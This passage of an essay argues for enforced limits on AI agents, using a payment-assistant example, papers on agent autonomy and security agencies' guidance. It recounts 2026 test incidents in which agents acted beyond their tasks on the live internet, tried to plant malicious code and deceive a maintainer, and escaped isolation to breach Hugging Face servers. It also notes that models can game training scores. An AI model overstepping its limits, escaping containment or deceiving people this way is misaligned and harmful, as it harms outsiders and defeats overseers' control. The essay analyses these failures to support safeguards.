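The first two premises are also true of people, and firms still employ people. The third applies more to software than to people. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, points out that a failure can spread through a system of agents faster than anyone can intervene. If the agents are copies of one design, they can also all make the same mistake at once.

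On the fourth premise, Reid and colleagues note that agents do unusually well at programming, where software can check the results. Success there is therefore weak evidence of how well they would do in a field such as law. Even 30,000 payments are little evidence of how the assistant would handle a request for €400,000, because the gate would have refused it. The cap also made the firm a poor target. Without it, fraudsters would try harder because they could steal the whole balance instead of €2,000.

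Opponents' best target is the fifth premise, because the other four could all be true and unbounded execution could still make sense if limits cost more than the losses they prevent. The conclusion is also modest, since it doesn't require a person to approve anything and a cap of €10 million would technically satisfy it. The firm still has to choose a cap low enough that it could bear the loss.

### Two papers against full autonomy

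*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that risks to people grow as users give up control. It describes five levels of agent. At the lowest level, the model's output does not affect what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between two paths. At the third, it selects tools and their parameters, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

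The last step matters most for security. At the first four levels, developers control which code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block communication with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can cause breaches the developers did not foresee. Mitchell and colleagues therefore prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control. They also recall a false alarm in 1980, when US computers indicated that over 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared several warning systems and found the mistake.

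The researchers collected claims about agents from research, marketing, surveys and news reports, and sorted the benefits and risks under 14 values, such as privacy and efficiency. They judged that risks to safety, privacy and security rise with autonomy. This method can identify plausible harms, but it can't measure how much risk each level of autonomy adds. Their statement that full autonomy has "no clear benefit" goes further than their analysis, in which efficiency and helpfulness can increase with autonomy.

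*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) defines full autonomy differently. A system at the first of its three levels pursues goals that people set, one at the second adapts to changes in its environment, and one at the third develops its own objectives. Full autonomy means the third level without responsible human oversight.

A central argument against unbounded execution is that a system able to replace its goal might adopt one that is disastrous for humanity. Training may not prevent this, because a model can earn high scores without doing what its designers wanted. Reading the model's stated reasoning may not reveal the problem either, since models sometimes leave out what influenced an answer.

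Some of the other arguments are weaker. AI incidents reported in the international media rose from under 100 to over 600 after February 2023, but more people were using AI and more journalists were covering it by then. Job losses are a concern with any effective automation, however strict its limits. The researchers also leave developers in each field to decide what responsible oversight involves, so their position could allow anything from approval of every action to a monthly review.

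Neither paper's "full autonomy" is the same as unbounded execution, as three versions of the payment assistant illustrate.

| Payment assistant | Unbounded execution? | Fully autonomous for Mitchell and colleagues? | Fully autonomous for Adewumi and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses fixed tools to pay the invoices it receives, and holds the bank credentials | Yes | No, because it cannot write its own code | No, because people set its goal |
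| Writes and runs code in an isolated environment, with a gate on payments | No | Yes in their table of levels, but no in their text, which requires code "beyond predefined constraints" | No, because people set its goal |
| Sets its own goals with nobody overseeing it, but uses fixed tools and cannot pay more than €2,000 | No | No, because it cannot write its own code | Yes |

The first version should worry the firm most. It is simple and pursues only the goal it was given, but one misread invoice or planted instruction could cost the firm its whole balance.

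### Objections to approval and objections to limits

Human approval slows agents far more than enforced limits do, but critics of restrictions often object to both together. If a clerk spends two minutes on each of 40 payments a day, approval takes 80 minutes, and every payment waits until the clerk is free. A deterministic gate as fast as Faramesh would add less than a tenth of a second in total to all 40.

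Adewumi and colleagues consider the objection that society would advance faster if people stopped being a bottleneck. They reply that removing people would make them redundant and take away their sense of value, but this doesn't help anyone harmed by the slower progress.

A better reply is that many limits cause no delay. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) uses the example of a cyber-defence agent that can change firewall and access rules. If the agent has to wait for approval at three in the morning, an intruder may reach more computers. The organisation could let it isolate up to ten computers immediately and require approval for more. The limit would still slow the response to a larger attack, but it would prevent a mistaken agent from disconnecting the whole network.

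**Reviewers add little.** In Anthropic's study, testers refused only about 14% of clearly dangerous commands. This is a strong argument against routine approval, but it makes enforced limits more important. If the clerk approves nearly everything, the €2,000 cap may be all that stops a payment of €18,400.

**Tight limits prevent useful work.** This objection does apply to enforced limits. Reid and colleagues consulted companies that use agents and found that many restrict customer-facing agents to narrow tasks, which makes them easier to control but less able to solve problems. Under Palumbo and colleagues' strictest policy, their agent failed more than half of the ordinary tasks it could otherwise complete.

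The payment assistant would lose little from limits on its actions, because the firm knows what a legitimate payment looks like and can send unusual ones to a person. But an agent that investigates an unfamiliar network fault may need steps that nobody could predict. The organisation can sometimes limit the effects instead, for example by letting the agent try anything, but only on a copy of the network. Where that is impossible, a limit will either block useful work or be too loose to prevent serious harm. Giving up the work is then reasonable only if the possible harm is severe enough.

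Competitive pressure is one argument for unbounded execution. A firm may fear losing customers to a competitor that drops its restrictions, and a government may fear falling behind another country that does the same. Restraint can put whoever adopts it alone at a disadvantage, but that doesn't make unbounded agents safe. Dropping approval also saves a competitor 80 minutes a day, far more than it would gain by dropping a fast gate. The objection is most serious for open-ended work, where limits block many useful actions. A rule that binds all competitors would remove the disadvantage there, but voluntary guidance would not.

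**Models may be able to handle more than they are allowed.** Zheng and colleagues' distinction between capability and permission gives a partial answer, since greater ability doesn't by itself justify greater authority. But a critic can reply that firms let experienced finance directors move large sums, so a sufficiently reliable agent should have the same freedom. Dykstra identifies four differences between delegating to people and delegating to software:

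- An employer can question or discipline an employee, and the law can hold the employee responsible. An agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless the organisation has assigned that responsibility.
- Meetings, sign-offs and audits suit the pace of human work, and agents can produce far more than these procedures can handle.
- An outsider has to deceive an employee to influence them, and firms train staff to resist this. Anyone who can place a document in front of an agent may be able to influence it.
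- People often say when they are unsure. An AI system may sound equally confident whether it is right or wrong.

These differences could shrink as models and institutions improve. But firms often limit their finance directors too, for instance by requiring a second signature on large transfers. If the assistant can safely handle more, the firm can raise its cap to €5,000 or €50,000. The objection therefore supports widening the limits rather than removing them.

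### What happened in 2026

In July 2026, agents being tested at two institutions took harmful actions against outsiders. One institution had left out a limit, and the other's limit failed.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceive one of its maintainers. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

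AISI had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the model developers' filters against cyber misuse. It hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and it hadn't designed its monitoring to follow the test as it ran. But the sandbox separating the agents from AISI's other systems held, and no agent tried to break out of it.

Earlier in the month, OpenAI had a barrier between its agents and the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models in internal cybersecurity tests got past the controls meant to isolate them. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and where Mitchell and her co-authors worked when they wrote their paper. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)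 adds that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one.

| | AISI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier to the internet | **Missing**, by choice | **Failed** |
| Protection of the institution's own systems | Held | **Failed** in part |
| Model safeguards | Cyber filters switched off | Reduced |
| Detection | General security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July, though the actions had begun on 25 July | Early signals could have led to a faster response |

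*AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) makes a similar distinction. Bhushan calls AISI's case an "authority failure", because the agents used access they already had to go beyond their task, and OpenAI's a "containment failure". Stronger containment would have helped OpenAI but not AISI, which needed a rule about what the agents could do with their internet connection. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during tests. Bhushan describes Anthropic's case as a "boundary failure", a term that could mean either that a limit was missing or that one failed.

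The incidents support the premise about errors, because neither institution wanted or expected these actions. AISI had set up some of the tasks incorrectly, which led the agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. But some agents went beyond the task even when their instructions were correct.

The premise about narrow evidence has the clearest support. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable.

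The incidents give less support to the premise about speed. AISI shut down the test within about an hour of the alarm, but the first unsanctioned action had happened three days earlier. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour behind the breach emerged more than two months before it. In both cases, closer monitoring might have given people time to intervene.

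AISI's figures do not measure how often agents take unsanctioned actions in ordinary use. Nine of its 43 runs with Mythos 5 apparently involved such actions, but these runs were not independent, because some agents reused accounts and material that an earlier agent had left behind. The test conditions were also deliberately permissive, and AISI is still unsure to what extent the agents believed the situation was a fictional exercise.

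Outsiders have checked only part of OpenAI's account. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a separate 91-page analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only events from 7 to 13 July. The account of the earlier warning signs therefore rests mainly on OpenAI's own investigation.

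The OpenAI incident also supports the objection that a firm that trusts its limits on agents may be taking more risk than it realises. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated, but they got out. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI considered the breach a failure of alignment (getting models to act as their developers intend) as much as a failure of security. Enforced limits are no substitute for a well-behaved model, but removing them would only have made it easier for the agents to reach the internet.

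OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* draws the lesson that security controls must be robust and independent of one another. If two independent barriers each fail 1% of the time, both fail together 0.01% of the time. If both depend on the same server, a single flaw can open both, and they may fail together close to 1% of the time. OpenAI's agents exploited vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure. This is a further reason for the firm to repeat its cap at the bank, because an agent that defeated the firm's own gate would still have to get past the bank's.

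### What official guidance asks for

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, released guidance together with the US National Security Agency and their counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the six agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They recommend both staged deployment and enforced limits:

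| Recommendation | Equivalent for the payment assistant |
|---|---|
| Increase access and autonomy in phases | Start with drafts or small payments |
| Use continuous evaluation to decide when to widen or withdraw autonomy | Raise the cap after good results and lower it after failures |
| Set constraints that agents cannot override | Enforce the €2,000 cap outside the model |
| Check authorisation at a central decision point for each request | Send every payment through the gate |
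| Require human approval for high-impact actions, with designers or operators deciding which ones | Let the finance department, not the assistant, decide which payments need approval |
| Stop and escalate when uncertain | Hold a payment if the supplier register is unavailable |

In one of their examples, similar to the running example, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its email, contracts and financial systems, and reviews those permissions only at the start. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took the actions.

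The agencies leave the difficult decisions to each organisation. They don't define low risk, set a number of trials for promotion or say when human approval may end. A cautious firm could conclude that paying suppliers is too risky for an agent, while another could decide that payments below €500 are low risk. The agencies also recommend mixing fixed rules with fallible checks, such as a second agent that compares new tasks with policy, but they don't require a deterministic gate for the most serious actions.

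The guidance has no legal force of its own. A firm that gave an agent unrestricted access to its bank account would be ignoring the agencies' recommendations, but would not be breaking the law for that reason alone. Laws may still apply to what the agent does.

The agencies had also recommended monitoring that could raise alerts or pause an agent while it worked, almost three months before AISI discovered that its test lacked purpose-built monitoring. The guidance is mainly for organisations that build or deploy agents, and a laboratory may need to give agents more freedom in order to test what they can do. But AISI has drawn much the same lessons. It is adding tighter network controls and monitoring that can block actions during a test, and its evaluators will now have to justify internet access each time.

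Reid and colleagues argue that because agents work too fast for human-paced oversight, organisations should rely more on operational guardrails and on controls that can keep up with the agents. They prescribe no particular controls, but direct readers to the agencies' guidance and to Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which the country's digital regulator released in 2026.

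### A stage to be reached or a permanent limit

Mitchell and colleagues think that people should always keep some control, even over artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could do most of what people can. Adewumi and colleagues say their position has no time limit, because they expect some of their arguments to hold however much AI improves. Both groups therefore think that no system should have full autonomy, as they define it.

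Zheng and colleagues reach a similar result without calling for a ban. Even at the highest of their five levels, the agent acts within policies that people have authorised, so their scale excludes unbounded execution. They expect most real applications to stay at the lowest three levels, and they require much stronger justification for the other two.

The six agencies take a more mixed view. They present some of their caution as temporary, advising organisations to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature. That leaves room for agents to take on riskier work later. But they attach no such condition to their advice never to grant unrestricted access.

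Some researchers want full autonomy. Adewumi and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues (2023), who called for fully autonomous AI, and Riesen (2022), who made a moral case for autonomous weapons that reliably obey the laws of war. Mitchell and colleagues also describe the argument that autonomous systems could make up for human error and irrationality. These are arguments for removing people from decisions, and most are compatible with an enforced limit. A weapon could choose its targets without human approval and still be physically unable to fire outside a set area, though that limit alone would not make its choices lawful.

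Unbounded execution is a poor final stage for the payment assistant because it adds little to a generous limit. As the assistant's record improves, the firm can raise the cap, add suppliers and stop requiring approval. Removing the gate would save a fraction of a second a day, and the only additional payments it would allow are those the firm had decided to forbid. If one of those were legitimate, a person could approve it or change the rule.

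The case is less clear for open-ended work, where people may be unable to write a limit that separates useful actions from disastrous ones. If agents eventually prove more reliable than the best limits anyone can write, and those limits block very valuable work, the fifth premise could fail. Nobody has shown this for an agent whose mistakes could be catastrophic, and evidence from bounded deployments could not show it directly, because those agents still had limits.
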